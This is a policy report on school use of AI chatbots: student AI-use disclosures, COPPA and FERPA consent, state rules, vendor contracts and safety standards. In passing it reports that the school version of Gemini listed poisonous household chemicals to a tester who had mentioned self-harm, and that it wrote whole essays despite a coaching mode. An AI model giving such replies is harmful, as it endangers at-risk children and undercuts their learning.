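> On Tuesday I asked Gemini for topic ideas. I wrote the first draft myself. Then I asked Gemini which sentences were unclear, and I rewrote four of them in my own words. I didn't use AI for my research. I didn't use any other AI tools.

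| Claim | What the teacher could check | Verifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini suggested topics on Tuesday | The conversation, if the student attaches it or an administrator looks it up | Yes, with help |
| She wrote the first draft herself | The revision history, for writing time and pasted text | Partly, since she could have copied from another screen |
| She rewrote four sentences in her own words | Gemini's feedback next to the edits in the document | Mostly, if the teacher has both |
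| She didn't use AI for research | Nothing direct. She may have read an AI summary above her search results without thinking of it as AI. | No |
| She used no other AI tools | Nothing on her personal accounts or her phone | No |

The teacher can best verify the help that the student disclosed and the assignment allowed. She can't verify the student's two denials, and any cheating would be in what the student denied. A detector might raise suspicion about the denials but couldn't establish whether they were true.

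It would help more for the teacher to talk with the student and ask why she changed a particular sentence, or which cause of the war she nearly left out. A student who did the work can usually answer, though she may do badly if she is nervous, and a student who cheated may do fine if well prepared. District 128 relies partly on this kind of check and may require students to show their understanding without technology.

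Talking to all 150 students for five minutes each would take 12.5 hours per assignment, while talking to ten chosen at random would take 50 minutes. Each student would have a 1 in 15 chance of being picked for a given essay, and about a 42 percent chance of being picked at least once over eight essays. Because the choice is random, an invitation to talk isn't an accusation.

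## Data protection and parental consent

A teacher can check a student's disclosure against the student's Gemini transcript only if someone has stored it. Two federal laws govern most of what companies and schools may do with these transcripts. COPPA (1998) applies to companies and protects only children under 13, while FERPA (1974) applies to schools and has no such age limit.

### Who can consent for a child under 13

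COPPA applies to "operators," the companies that run online services and either direct them to children or know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. An operator must notify the parent and get verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses that information, with a few exceptions. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, says schools aren't operators because they are usually part of local government. When a school has fourth-graders use a chatbot, COPPA's duties therefore fall on the vendor rather than the school.

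The school can consent in the parents' place. According to an older post by the FTC, this works as follows:

1. The vendor tells the school what it collects from children and how it uses and discloses the information.
2. The school authorizes the collection.
3. The vendor may presume that the school has the parents' consent.

The vendor doesn't have to check whether the school asked any parents, but the school can consent to data collection only for an educational purpose "and for no other commercial purpose." For example, a district can authorize a chatbot to collect a ten-year-old's answers to coach her in fractions, but not to let the company use those answers to advertise toys to her.

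Without the school's consent, the vendor would have to reach each parent and confirm that an adult had replied. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) allows several methods, including a payment card, a quiz that a child couldn't pass, and a photo ID matched to the parent's face. Parents may not bother with these steps. One industry program told the agency that when companies offered verification through a refundable card charge, parents used it at most 11 percent of the time. The amended rule no longer requires a charge, which should help a little, but a teacher with 25 students would still be unlikely to get an answer from every family.

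The FTC published this version of the rule on April 22, 2025, and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of it. Several changes affect chatbots:

- **Third parties.** A company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's information to another company, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC doesn't count disclosure for training AI as integral.
- **Retention.** A company may keep the information only as long as it reasonably needs it for the purpose it collected it for, and FTC officials stress that this can never mean indefinitely. It must publish its retention policy.
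- **Voice.** A company that uses the rule's exception for audio, which lets it record a child's voice without a parent's consent, must delete the recording immediately after responding to the request.
- **Biometrics.** Personal information now includes biometric identifiers that software can use to recognize someone.

When a small company sells schools a reading chatbot that runs on a larger company's model, it has to send each child's message to the larger company to get an answer, so this disclosure is integral to the service. The larger company needs separate parental consent to train its next model on the messages. The third-party provision doesn't settle what happens when one company both collects the messages and builds the model, as Google does. For school accounts, the limit to educational purposes may rule out such training, though it can be hard to distinguish improving a school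 product from training a general one.

The FTC had also proposed writing the school's power to consent into the rule. It dropped the proposal, at least for now, because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA that might have conflicted with it. Districts can still consent for parents, as K-12 Dive confirms, but under guidance that dates back to 1999.

### When a vendor counts as a school official

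Under FERPA, a school generally needs a parent's written consent before it shares personal information from a student's education records. Once the student turns 18, the decision is hers. School software mostly relies on an exception for "school officials," which can include a company. FERPA's regulations set these conditions:

- The company does a job that the school would otherwise give to its own employees.
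- The school directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the records only for the purpose the school shared them for, and doesn't pass them on without authority.
- The company fits the definition of a school official with a "legitimate educational interest" that the school gives parents in its yearly FERPA notice.

Districts usually establish control over a company's use of student records through a contract. A chatbot that a district licenses for tutoring can meet all four conditions of FERPA's school official exception, and the district then doesn't need parental consent under FERPA. A chatbot that a teacher signed up for on her own will probably fail the control requirement, because the district has no agreement with the company and can't make it delete student data.

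FERPA covers a chatbot conversation only if it is an education record, meaning that it relates directly to a student and is maintained by the school or someone acting for it. A saved chat on a school account probably qualifies. Florida's new rule, described below, treats such chats as education records, since it requires districts' AI tools to keep records of students' interactions so that parents can see them under FERPA.

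COPPA and FERPA can overlap. For a 10-year-old on a school account, the district needs a basis for consent under COPPA and a basis for sharing records under FERPA. For a 15-year-old, only the FERPA requirement applies, and no federal law requires anyone to ask her parents before she uses a school chatbot.

### One message on two accounts

Maya Ortiz, a hypothetical seventh-grader, turned 13 last month. During a fractions exercise she types, "I'm Maya Ortiz and I can't concentrate because my mom is in the hospital." The table compares what happens to that sentence in Gemini on her school account and in ChatGPT for Teens on her phone.

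| | Gemini, school account | ChatGPT for Teens, personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores it | Google, on the district's behalf | OpenAI |
| For how long | As long as the district's retention rule requires, even if Maya deletes it | Generally until Maya deletes it. OpenAI's consumer policy in 2025 was to erase deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. |
| Who at school may read it | Administrators, through Google Vault, and whoever handles alerts if the district has monitoring software | No one |
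| Whether her parents may read it | Yes, if they make a FERPA request and the chat still exists | Not through their own linked account |
| Who at the company may read it | Google told schools in 2024 that people wouldn't review these chats | Trained reviewers, if OpenAI's systems flag it |
| Whether it trains a model | No, under the same 2024 commitment | It may, unless Maya or a linked parent has switched that off |

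If Maya types her sentence into the school account, a district contract keeps it out of training data, but an assistant principal with Vault access could find it next year while investigating something else. Nobody at school can see what she types on her phone, though the company might use it to train a future model. A privacy lawyer would probably choose the school account for her, although a 13-year-old may well care more about whether the assistant principal can read her sentence than whether a company trains a model on it.

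If Maya were still 12, the district could consent for her under COPPA, but little else about the school account would change. If she signed up for ChatGPT with a false birth date, she would lose most of the law's protection, because a general-purpose service has COPPA duties toward a child only once it actually knows she is under 13.

### New York City's vendor review

Before a school in New York City can use a program with students, the program has to pass the city's Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), which New York City Public Schools uses to confirm that the vendor meets the requirements of Education Law 2-d. This state law requires every vendor to sign an agreement on how it will handle student information, explain what information it collects and how it protects that information, and meet recognized security standards. The five high school AI pilots also had to pass ERMA.

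The city also forbids schools and staff from accepting free software that would normally cost money. This stops vendors from getting around the review by giving a teacher a free trial and letting the class come to depend on it. An online portal lists the approved tools, but it requires a staff login, and the city tells parents to ask the principal instead.

The ERMA review covers privacy and security. The city says the review doesn't yet cover algorithmic bias, effects on equity, or whether students learn from a program, and has promised to build the capacity to evaluate them. Neither the current review nor the promised additions explicitly include testing a chatbot's replies to students.

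A chatbot can pass a privacy review and still be unsafe for students to talk to. The review covers which servers hold a student's message, who has access to it, and when the company deletes it. But the danger may be in the chatbot's reply. The school version of Gemini, for example, listed poisonous household chemicals for a tester who had mentioned self-harm. A privacy reviewer would have no reason to notice that reply, because encryption protects it as well as it protects a good one. A vendor can also replace the model behind a product without changing how it stores data, so a chatbot that behaved well in the spring may behave differently in the fall under the same signed agreement.

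Parents could misunderstand ERMA's privacy review if they hear that the city has "reviewed and approved" a chatbot and assume that somebody has talked to it. Florida's rule goes somewhat further on paper by requiring an extra review of whether AI tools for prekindergarten through fifth grade are suitable for children's age and development. But it lets districts choose the method, and a reviewer could base the decision on the vendor's brochure.

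### What students and staff type in

A district can also limit what people enter into AI tools. Boston's proposed policy does this for unapproved tools, and Oklahoma's law requires every district policy to address data protection and minimization. These rules work reasonably well for files but less well for conversation, because students don't think of something like "my mom is in the hospital" as data.

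Telling students to leave out their names helps somewhat on a personal account, but a school account is already linked to the student. Other details can also identify her. If she writes that her mother teaches third grade at the school across the street, many people in town could work out who she is. A strict ban on personal information would also make a worried student's message a violation, which is a bad way to begin a conversation with her. Telling students in one sentence which adults can read what they type would be more useful.

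Staff can expose far more data at once, and Britten found that staff misuse of AI had mostly posed greater risks than students' use. A student's special education plan can include her diagnosis, test results and family circumstances. A teacher could paste 12 of these plans into a personal chatbot account in a few minutes to get help rewriting them. The chatbot company is very unlikely to count as a school official, so the teacher would probably have disclosed 12 students' records without the consent FERPA requires.

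Britten gave no count of incidents, so the comparison is an experienced observer's impression, but it is plausible. Students mostly reveal things about themselves and their friends, while a teacher or counselor has access to files on hundreds of children. Removing names before pasting helps, but a plan for the only deaf student in a small school still identifies her. An approved tool covered by a contract is safer, and teachers are more likely to use it if it's as good as the one on their phones.

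### Notice, opt-in and opt-out

COPPA lets schools consent on parents' behalf, which leaves many parents out of the decision. Some states have started to involve them again. Florida's State Board of Education voted on September 16, 2026, to require AI provisions in the internet safety policy of every district and charter school (WLRN, *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges*, 2026). Parents will have to opt in before their children interact directly with AI tools for instruction (Saunders, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, 2026).

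The Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, as put to the board, gives districts until July 1, 2027, to adopt the changes. When a district approves a tool, it must tell parents in plain language the tool's name, the grades and subjects it will be used in, how students will interact with it, and how to object to its content. If students will use the tool directly, the notice must also offer the opt-in and describe an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access." Districts must keep a public list of approved tools and report to the state how often and for how long students use each one, though not student by student.

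Oklahoma's law instead lets students use student-facing AI unless a parent objects in writing, which the parent can do at any time. The yearly disclosure the law requires must also state the extent to which districts share student data. A student whose parent objects keeps access to "core instructional content," but the law doesn't guarantee an alternative of similar quality.

The difference between the two defaults comes down to parents who don't answer. In an invented class of 30, suppose 18 parents want their children to use a chatbot, 3 object, and 9 never open the email:

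| Rule | Students who use it | Students who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Florida: opt-in | 18 | 12 |
| Oklahoma: opt-out | 27 | 3 |

The nine families that didn't respond probably include some who would object if they understood the notice and others who would be glad of the help. Opt-in protects the first group but may shut out the second, including children whose parents work nights or don't read English well. Oklahoma's default has the reverse effect. Opt-in better fits the ordinary meaning of consent, but a Florida teacher with 12 students on the alternative would have to run two lessons and may skip the chatbot for everyone, which some supporters of the rule would probably be content with.

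Florida's requirement of a comparable alternative also complicates selling AI tutors to districts. If a district can show that a program without AI teaches just as well, a school board member may reasonably ask why the district is paying for the AI tutor.

Neither state's consent rule applies to a chatbot on a student's own phone. The rules are less clear about AI features embedded in other software. Florida's definition covers generative AI that a school makes available to students "for educational purposes," which includes an AI tutor inside a reading program. It is debatable whether the definition also covers the AI summary above a student's search results. A district that decided it did would need parents' permission for ordinary web searches.

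### Privacy against safety

Privacy law pushes companies and schools to collect little personal data and delete it soon, but a chatbot needs more information about a child to adapt its answers to her age or detect that she is in trouble.

Checking age creates a conflict under COPPA that is sharpest on personal accounts. A company has to learn a child's age to know whether COPPA protects her, but COPPA restricts the data it can collect to find out. *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says FTC leaders have acknowledged this tension. On February 25, 2026, the agency said it wouldn't act against companies that collect children's data without parental consent solely to verify age, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won’t Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026). The companies must delete the data appropriately, use accurate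 methods, and give parents and children clear notice, according to *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The statement removes one obstacle but still leaves companies a reason not to check ages. A company that checks learns which users are under 13 and must then meet COPPA's requirements for them. One person interviewed by the IAPP said this "puts companies in a bind." A general-purpose service that avoids finding out has fewer duties, even if children under 13 use it.

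Schools have much less of a problem here, because they already know how old their students are.

Spotting danger is harder to reconcile with privacy. Maya's sentence about the hospital is sad but not alarming. If she writes two weeks later that she has stopped sleeping, and after another week that nothing matters anymore, only a person or program with all three messages could see the pattern. Deleting chats every night would make that impossible, but keeping them for years would leave a sentence she typed at 13 searchable when she is 17.

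Florida's rule requires AI tools to keep records of students' interactions for at least 30 days. That would be just long enough to preserve Maya's three messages, and it gives parents some time to ask for them. But a parent who starts to worry in November may find that September's chats are gone. Neither the rule nor FERPA sets a maximum retention period, and COPPA's limit applies to companies, not to a district that wants to keep its own copy.

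The Florida Department of Education text also forbids AI tools from subjecting students to "undisclosed behavior monitoring, social scoring, or psychological profiling." Software that connected Maya's messages over three weeks would come close to profiling, so a district that wanted it should at least tell families. Another clause bars districts from deploying AI designed to meet students' social or emotional needs. A Florida district therefore can't choose a chatbot built to help Maya with her worry, although the chatbot it does use may keep a record of it.

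Oklahoma's law contains a similar conflict. Districts must take reasonable steps to minimize the student data they share with AI tools, but they must also have an educator review AI outputs before anyone uses them in instruction or feedback. Read literally, the review requirement rules out any chatbot that answers students live, because no teacher can approve each reply first. Districts will presumably interpret it as requiring general oversight, but even that means adults reading more of what students write.

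Much of this conflict is about how long schools keep conversations and who can open them, and a district can set different rules for different chats. It could delete ordinary chats after a month or two, let a counselor keep the few that raise a real concern, and require other staff to record a reason before searching either kind. Staff would still miss a student whose trouble builds slowly over a year. Maya's sentence about her mother would also be gone by the end of the semester, unless a counselor had read it and talked to her.

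## What schools can require of vendors

A school rule can forbid a student to have a chatbot write her essay. A contract can require a chatbot that won't write it for her, which still helps if she ignores the rule. School systems have five main ways to change the product as well as the student's conduct:

- **Purchase conditions.** The district puts terms in its contract, and the vendor risks losing the sale or paying damages if it breaks them.
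- **Published standards.** A government describes what a safe product does, and schools can refuse products that fall short.
- **Public testing.** A public body tries products out and shares the results with schools.
- **Law.** A legislature binds the vendor whether or not a school buys anything.
- **Running a chatbot.** The school system sets the chatbot's instructions and filters itself.

Only a law reaches the chatbot on a student's personal account. The other four methods depend on the school choosing or supplying the product.

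### Contract terms

The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest US teachers' union, has written terms that a district can add to its existing contract with a technology company. Microsoft agreed to them in September 2026. According to Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2026), there are ten principles, including these:

- The company may not train AI models on student or educator data.
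- It may not supply "companion-style" chatbots "designed to foster emotional attachment."
- It must report a data breach within 72 hours.
- The district can end the agreement and seek damages if the company breaks the terms.

The last clause gives a district much more than a company's public promise would. The clause on companion chatbots is weaker because it depends on what the designers intended. If a student becomes attached to a general-purpose chatbot, the company can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it never designed the product for that.

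Kelly Clancy, the New York parent leader, called the terms "a giant nothingburger" that failed to address AI's effects on learning and well-being. None of the four terms above would stop a chatbot from writing an essay. Amelia Vance, a student privacy attorney, told Keierleber that this was far from the first industry-led effort.

Microsoft says about two dozen districts have expressed interest in adding the terms, though that doesn't mean they have signed them. Anthropic has also accepted the terms, but for now they mainly protect teachers because the company bars minors from using Claude.

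### Two American model policies

A model policy is a draft for a legislature or school board to adopt or adapt. *Guardrails for AI-Powered Educational Tools in K-12 Schools* (2026) is a draft state law from ExcelinEd, an education policy group founded by former Florida governor Jeb Bush. *Student-First AI Policy* (autumn 2026) is a draft for local districts that the Parabola Center for Law and Policy wrote with the Critical Internet Studies Institute and Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against commercial pressure on children.

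| | ExcelinEd, February 2026 | Student-First |
|---|---|---|
| Who vets products | The state sets criteria and publishes a list of the tools it has reviewed | The district, through the policy's vetting process |
| Evidence of safety and privacy | Mostly the vendor's own documents and evaluations | Independent evidence |
| Evidence that students learn | Section left blank | Independent evidence |
| Effect on a new, unstudied tool | Schools may use it if it meets the minimum requirements | Students may not use it yet |

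ExcelinEd's most distinctive clause requires vendors whose tools include a chatbot to keep auditable records of all student conversations. Authorized school and district staff can read them, and so can parents who ask. The draft lets each state set the retention period.

Other clauses would change what happens during a lesson:

- Teachers can switch the AI on or off, or limit it, for a particular assignment. Katy's rule for seventh-graders needs this kind of setting.
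- The tool limits how far it will complete assignments or generate answers for students.
- It doesn't enter into personal or emotional relationships with them.
- It detects unsafe exchanges, redirects the student to her work, and notifies teachers of repeated violations.

The last of these is a poor fit for a student in distress. A student who writes once that she wants to die hasn't committed a repeated violation, and sending her back to her math work would be the wrong response. A separate clause gives the vendor 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state and the district. That is far too slow to help the student, though the report is useful for fixing the product.

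The draft law also applies only to tools that use generative AI to "directly deliver instruction," and it exempts classroom management systems and software that isn't designed to teach. It would almost certainly not cover Google's AI search summaries, and Google could argue that it doesn't cover the Gemini tab in Classroom either. The draft contains no penalties, so a state would have to add some or rely on districts to cancel contracts.

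The two policies would treat the school version of Gemini differently. When Common Sense Media tested it, Guided Learning wrote whole essays, and staff had few ways to get alerts. If ExcelinEd's law covered Gemini, both problems would count against it, but Google could fix them and document the changes itself. The Student-First policy would require someone independent to show that the product was safe, private and effective before students could use it.

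No district seems to have adopted either model. ExcelinEd's is for legislatures, so a district would have to rewrite it first. The Parabola Center invites readers to sign up for news of efforts to get its policy adopted, but its website doesn't name any district that has adopted it. The center consulted groups including the Massachusetts Teachers Association and Schools Beyond Screens, which have both campaigned for moratoriums, so the policy has organized supporters who could take it to school boards.

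Those supporters see the policy as a second step, to follow Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026), which would bar students from using any generative AI product for five years, with two exceptions. A district could use the pause to set up its vetting process. It could also adopt the vetting rule without the moratorium, and if no product passed, the effect would be much like a moratorium with no end date.

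ExcelinEd has since moved closer to the other side on evidence. The October update in its *Preparing Our Schools* (2026) lets vendors choose between meeting the evidence standards in the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal school law, and signing contracts that tie payment to measurable student outcomes. New tools can enter a state "sandbox," a supervised pilot with independent review, and parents can opt their children out.

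How strict an evidence requirement is depends on which of the four tiers in the federal Every Student Succeeds Act a state picks. The highest tier requires a well-designed experiment, while the lowest requires only a research-based reason to expect the product to help and continuing efforts to study its effects. A reading chatbot that no one has tested on students could qualify for the lowest tier, because research supports practicing reading. Payment by results has a similar weakness, because most students improve over a year anyway, and without a comparison group a district could pay the vendor for progress that teachers produced.

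### England's product standards

England has gone further than either American model in describing how a school chatbot should behave. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards for products that companies supply to schools. The department first published them in January 2025 and a year later added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. More than 1,000 pupils took part in discussions in schools before the update, according to *Generative AI in Education* (2026), a set of slides on the standards' development.

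| Area | What a product for students should do |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Block harmful content throughout a conversation, adjust to age and special needs, catch misspellings and other languages, and work on any device where the student uses a school account |
| Monitoring | Record prompts and responses, and alert staff to harmful searches and to disclosures that suggest a student is at risk |
| Cognitive development | Start with hints, give a full solution only after a genuine attempt, and report how often students ask the system to do their thinking |
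| Emotional development | Avoid phrases such as "I think" and characters that seem like people, and enforce time limits that students can't bypass |
| Mental health | Look for signs of distress, direct the student to human help, and alert the school's safeguarding lead where appropriate |

The safeguarding lead is the staff member responsible for child protection. A school has to enter this person's contact details, and the product has to confirm them, before anyone can use it. This ensures that someone is set up to receive the alert from the first day. An American district has to arrange a recipient itself.

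Several of the standards address failures that testers found in Gemini, such as safeguards that weakened in long conversations and responses that didn't vary with a child's age. Companies are also supposed to test every new model before releasing it in a product. This closes a gap in privacy reviews, where reviewers can approve a chatbot and miss a later change in what it tells students.

The rules on thinking are specific enough to test. If a student pastes in an algebra problem and asks for the answer, the chatbot should ask her to attempt the first step, give a hint if she gets stuck, and show the full solution only after she has tried. If she wants to switch from this coaching mode to one that gives solutions freely, the product should slow her down or ask her teacher for approval. Google's Guided Learning has no such barrier unless a teacher locks the class into that mode.

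A "genuine" attempt is harder for software to recognize. A student can type a random number to unlock the solution, but a rule that rejected all wrong attempts would withhold it from the students who need the most help. The department also counts pasting text into an answer box as a sign that a student may be offloading her thinking, but she may have written that text herself in another program.

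The Department for Education's rules on emotional language could make a chatbot seem cold to a student with bad news. If she writes that her parents are separating, the product should avoid "I'm sorry," because that implies it has feelings, and its language should be "non-validating." It could still write, "This may be hard to deal with alone. Is there a teacher you could talk to today?" The department wants this restraint because she might turn to a warmer chatbot instead of the teacher. Its *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* cited high-profile cases that had raised fears of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

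Privacy and safety conflict here as they do in American schools. Products should store only the data that monitoring requires, but they should also detect nighttime use, repeated greetings and reluctance to end a session. The standards partly resolve this by giving different information to different adults. Teachers get reports on how much personal material a student shares, without the content, and the safeguarding lead is told about worrying patterns. False alarms remain likely because the signs of distress include any mention of depression or psychosis, which could come up in an essay on *Hamlet*.

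Checking compliance is the weakest part, because suppliers are supposed to provide evidence but schools have mostly had to take their word for it. Teachmate (2026), whose teacher platform has more than 380,000 users, published a table showing how it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had worked with the department to develop the standards, which probably helps them understand the rules, but the company was still assessing itself. Oak National Academy, a public body that produces lesson materials, has also assessed its own tools, as Urquhart describes in *How our AI tools exceed the DfE's latest safety standards*.

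The government has encouraged, but not required, companies to comply with the standards, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education*. Some of the underlying duties, such as those on data protection, are legally binding, but there is no general ban on selling schools a chatbot that says "I think." The Department for Education's *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025) says staff should always follow the standards, which leaves schools to decide whether a supplier's claims are true.

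By June 2026 the Department for Education was consulting on a certification scheme for education technology and AI products. A certificate would spare each school from repeating the same checks, provided the certifier tests the product instead of just reading the supplier's table. The scheme would also have to settle what the standards mean in practice. An Oxford group has been collecting hypothetical examples of compliance, failure and borderline cases for the consultation, according to AIEOU's *Call for Submissions*.

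### Delaware's testing lab and Australia's school chatbot

Delaware has started testing products before settling every standard. K-12 Dive reports that the state's education department runs an AI assurance lab, which tries out school tools within limits the state sets. Teachers use the tools, the lab gathers data from them, and the state uses the results to advise districts on what to buy. The lab can also warn districts about early problems and share good practices.

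The state's education secretary, Cynthia Marten, said the lab is needed because not every district can keep testing large numbers of tools. She also acknowledged that "we don't yet have enough evidence for what it does for learning." The lab's public description doesn't include the number of tools tested or rejected, so it's hard to tell how demanding the lab is.

Teachers' reports can show that a program confuses students or wastes class time, but they are less likely to show how a chatbot answers at midnight when a student says she has stopped eating. To learn that, the lab would need testers to pose as students in long conversations, as Common Sense Media's testers did. These tests take days or weeks, while measuring learning usually takes a school year, so a lab could publish safety results long before it knew whether a tool helped students learn.

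New South Wales, Australia, built its own chatbot, NSWEduChat. The state's education department began a trial in 16 public schools in early 2024 and later expanded it to 50. In October 2025, it opened the chatbot to public school students in Year 5 (about age 10) and above. The department restricts it to educational topics and has it ask guiding questions instead of writing essays.

A school system that runs its own chatbot can change the chatbot's instructions without persuading a vendor, and it can keep the conversations on systems it controls. If teachers report that the chatbot gives away answers to fractions problems, staff can start fixing it the same week. By contrast, American districts have asked Google for search results without AI and been refused.

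But running a chatbot is expensive, and a school system generally rents the underlying model from a technology company, whose updates can change how the chatbot behaves. The education department also both supplies and evaluates the chatbot, so it has a reason to report success. The number of schools and year groups with access to NSWEduChat shows only who may use it, and many students in the American tutoring trials never opened the tool they had. To judge a public chatbot, parents would need to know how many students use it in an ordinary week, how it performs in outside safety tests, and whether its users learn more than similar students without it.

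### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was one of the first state laws on companion chatbots. It defines them as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, a company can't avoid the law just by advertising its product for homework.

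As enacted in 2025, SB 243 requires the companies that offer these chatbots to:

- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services;
- tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break;
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct;
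- report to the state each year, from July 2027, on their crisis referrals and protocols.

Someone harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is higher. Neither ExcelinEd's draft nor England's standards give families this remedy.

SB 243 has no general exemption for school products, but it exempts chatbots used only for certain purposes, such as customer service, technical assistance or analyzing source material. A program that only turns a class reading into flashcards could probably qualify under the source-material exemption. A general-purpose chatbot that will discuss a breakup on a school account is much less likely to qualify, though a court might first have to decide whether it meets the law's definition of a companion chatbot.

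New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages but defines the product more narrowly. It covers only systems that retain information from earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. It probably wouldn't cover a tutoring program that keeps nothing from earlier sessions.

Even where these laws cover a school chatbot, they do little about how students use it in class. A reminder shown every three hours won't appear in a 50-minute lesson, and SB 243 doesn't stop a chatbot from writing essays or require it to alert a school or parent in a crisis. The laws are more useful at home, where students talk to chatbots that districts have no contract for.

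In August 2026, the US Department of Education asked schools to find out whether technology works, for whom, and under what conditions, but it left rulemaking to states and districts, according to EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts*.

### Small districts

A district with 900 students can't expect Google to rewrite a contract for it. It may not have a lawyer on staff or anyone who knows how to test a chatbot. Purchase conditions could therefore protect students in large districts while smaller districts are left with the vendor's standard terms.

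Shared terms can help small districts that can't negotiate their own. Microsoft, for example, has already agreed to the teachers' union's rider. The Utah State Board of Education's draft *Model Instructional Technology and Artificial Intelligence Policy* includes templates for reviewing a tool and for telling the public which tools a district has approved.

States can also vet products for districts. If 100 districts each spend 10 hours per product reviewing the same 40 products, the reviews take 40,000 hours in total. A state office could spend 100 hours on each product, ten times as long, and finish in 4,000 hours. But a mistake by the state office would reach all 100 districts, so they would still need a quick way to report problems and switch a product off.

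*District Leaders Navigate AI Governance and Equity on Uneven Ground* (2026), a George Mason University brief, draws on interviews with nine leaders from seven Virginia districts in summer 2025. The leaders wanted more central vetting of AI tools, partly because students in one district could otherwise get a tool that a neighboring district forbids. The sample is too small to represent the country, and all seven districts were already adopting AI. Smaller or less prepared districts would presumably need the help more.

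The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026) argues that states and the federal education department already have the purchasing and oversight powers they need. If so, a state could start without waiting for a new law.

### Free tools

Purchase conditions don't cover products that teachers get for free. One Virginia leader complained of vendors who give teachers a free product and then use the district's data to train their models. The district responded by blocking all unapproved AI tools on its network. A district can also attach its conditions to approval, as ExcelinEd's draft does by covering "procurement, approval and continued use."

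Another Virginia district lets teachers request tools. An AI committee checks each tool's cost and practicality, and whether the district already has something similar. An instructional coordinator then writes a letter explaining why the tool is needed, which the district's lawyers use when negotiating with the vendor. This gives teachers an official way to get new tools, but those who need one quickly may not wait for approval.

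A district also has to know what its schools are using. The Massachusetts Teachers Association offers a sample information request that local unions can use to ask the employer for the name and version of every AI program in use or awaiting use, and the data each one collects. Unions can make this request under the state's bargaining law, so it could reveal tools adopted without a purchase.

Vendors can also add AI through an update to software the district already has, as Google did with Gemini in Classroom. A contract could require the vendor to treat each new AI feature as a new product and keep it off until the district approves it. This condition would not apply to a student's free personal account.

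### Whether any tool could pass

A strict evidence rule might leave schools with no approved tools. This is a serious problem for the Student-First policy, because measuring a small gain in learning takes many students. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation, a simple experiment with individual students needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

students in each group, or more than 3,100 altogether. Earlier test scores can reduce that number, but assigning whole classes to use the tool or not, as schools often have to, usually raises it. A district with 900 students can't produce this evidence alone. By the time a larger study comes out, the company may have replaced the model.

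Districts also face a circular problem if they require evidence of how a chatbot affects students before they adopt it, because nobody can gather that evidence unless some students use it. If every district made this demand, the evidence would have to come from research trials.

The Parabola Center acknowledges that its standards are high but considers them necessary. Its supporters can reply that an empty list isn't a failure of the rule if no product qualifies. Schools taught without chatbots until a few years ago, and new medicines also require trials before general use. Trials with parental consent would let researchers gather the required evidence before schools adopt a product. Companies that want to sell to millions of students can afford to fund these trials, but someone else should run them.

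The comparison with medicine is less convincing for low-risk uses. A program that points out missing commas for 15 minutes a week doesn't need the same proof as a chatbot that will talk to a 10-year-old about anything. Districts also buy textbooks and worksheets without experiments on this scale, so a strict rule for AI alone could keep out a good program and leave a worse worksheet in use.

A district could require independent safety tests before any student uses a chatbot and repeat the main ones whenever the model changes. It could then allow a limited pilot and require evidence of learning before renewing the contract. Pilot students would use a product that might not teach them anything, but the district would already have checked how it responds when a student is in danger.
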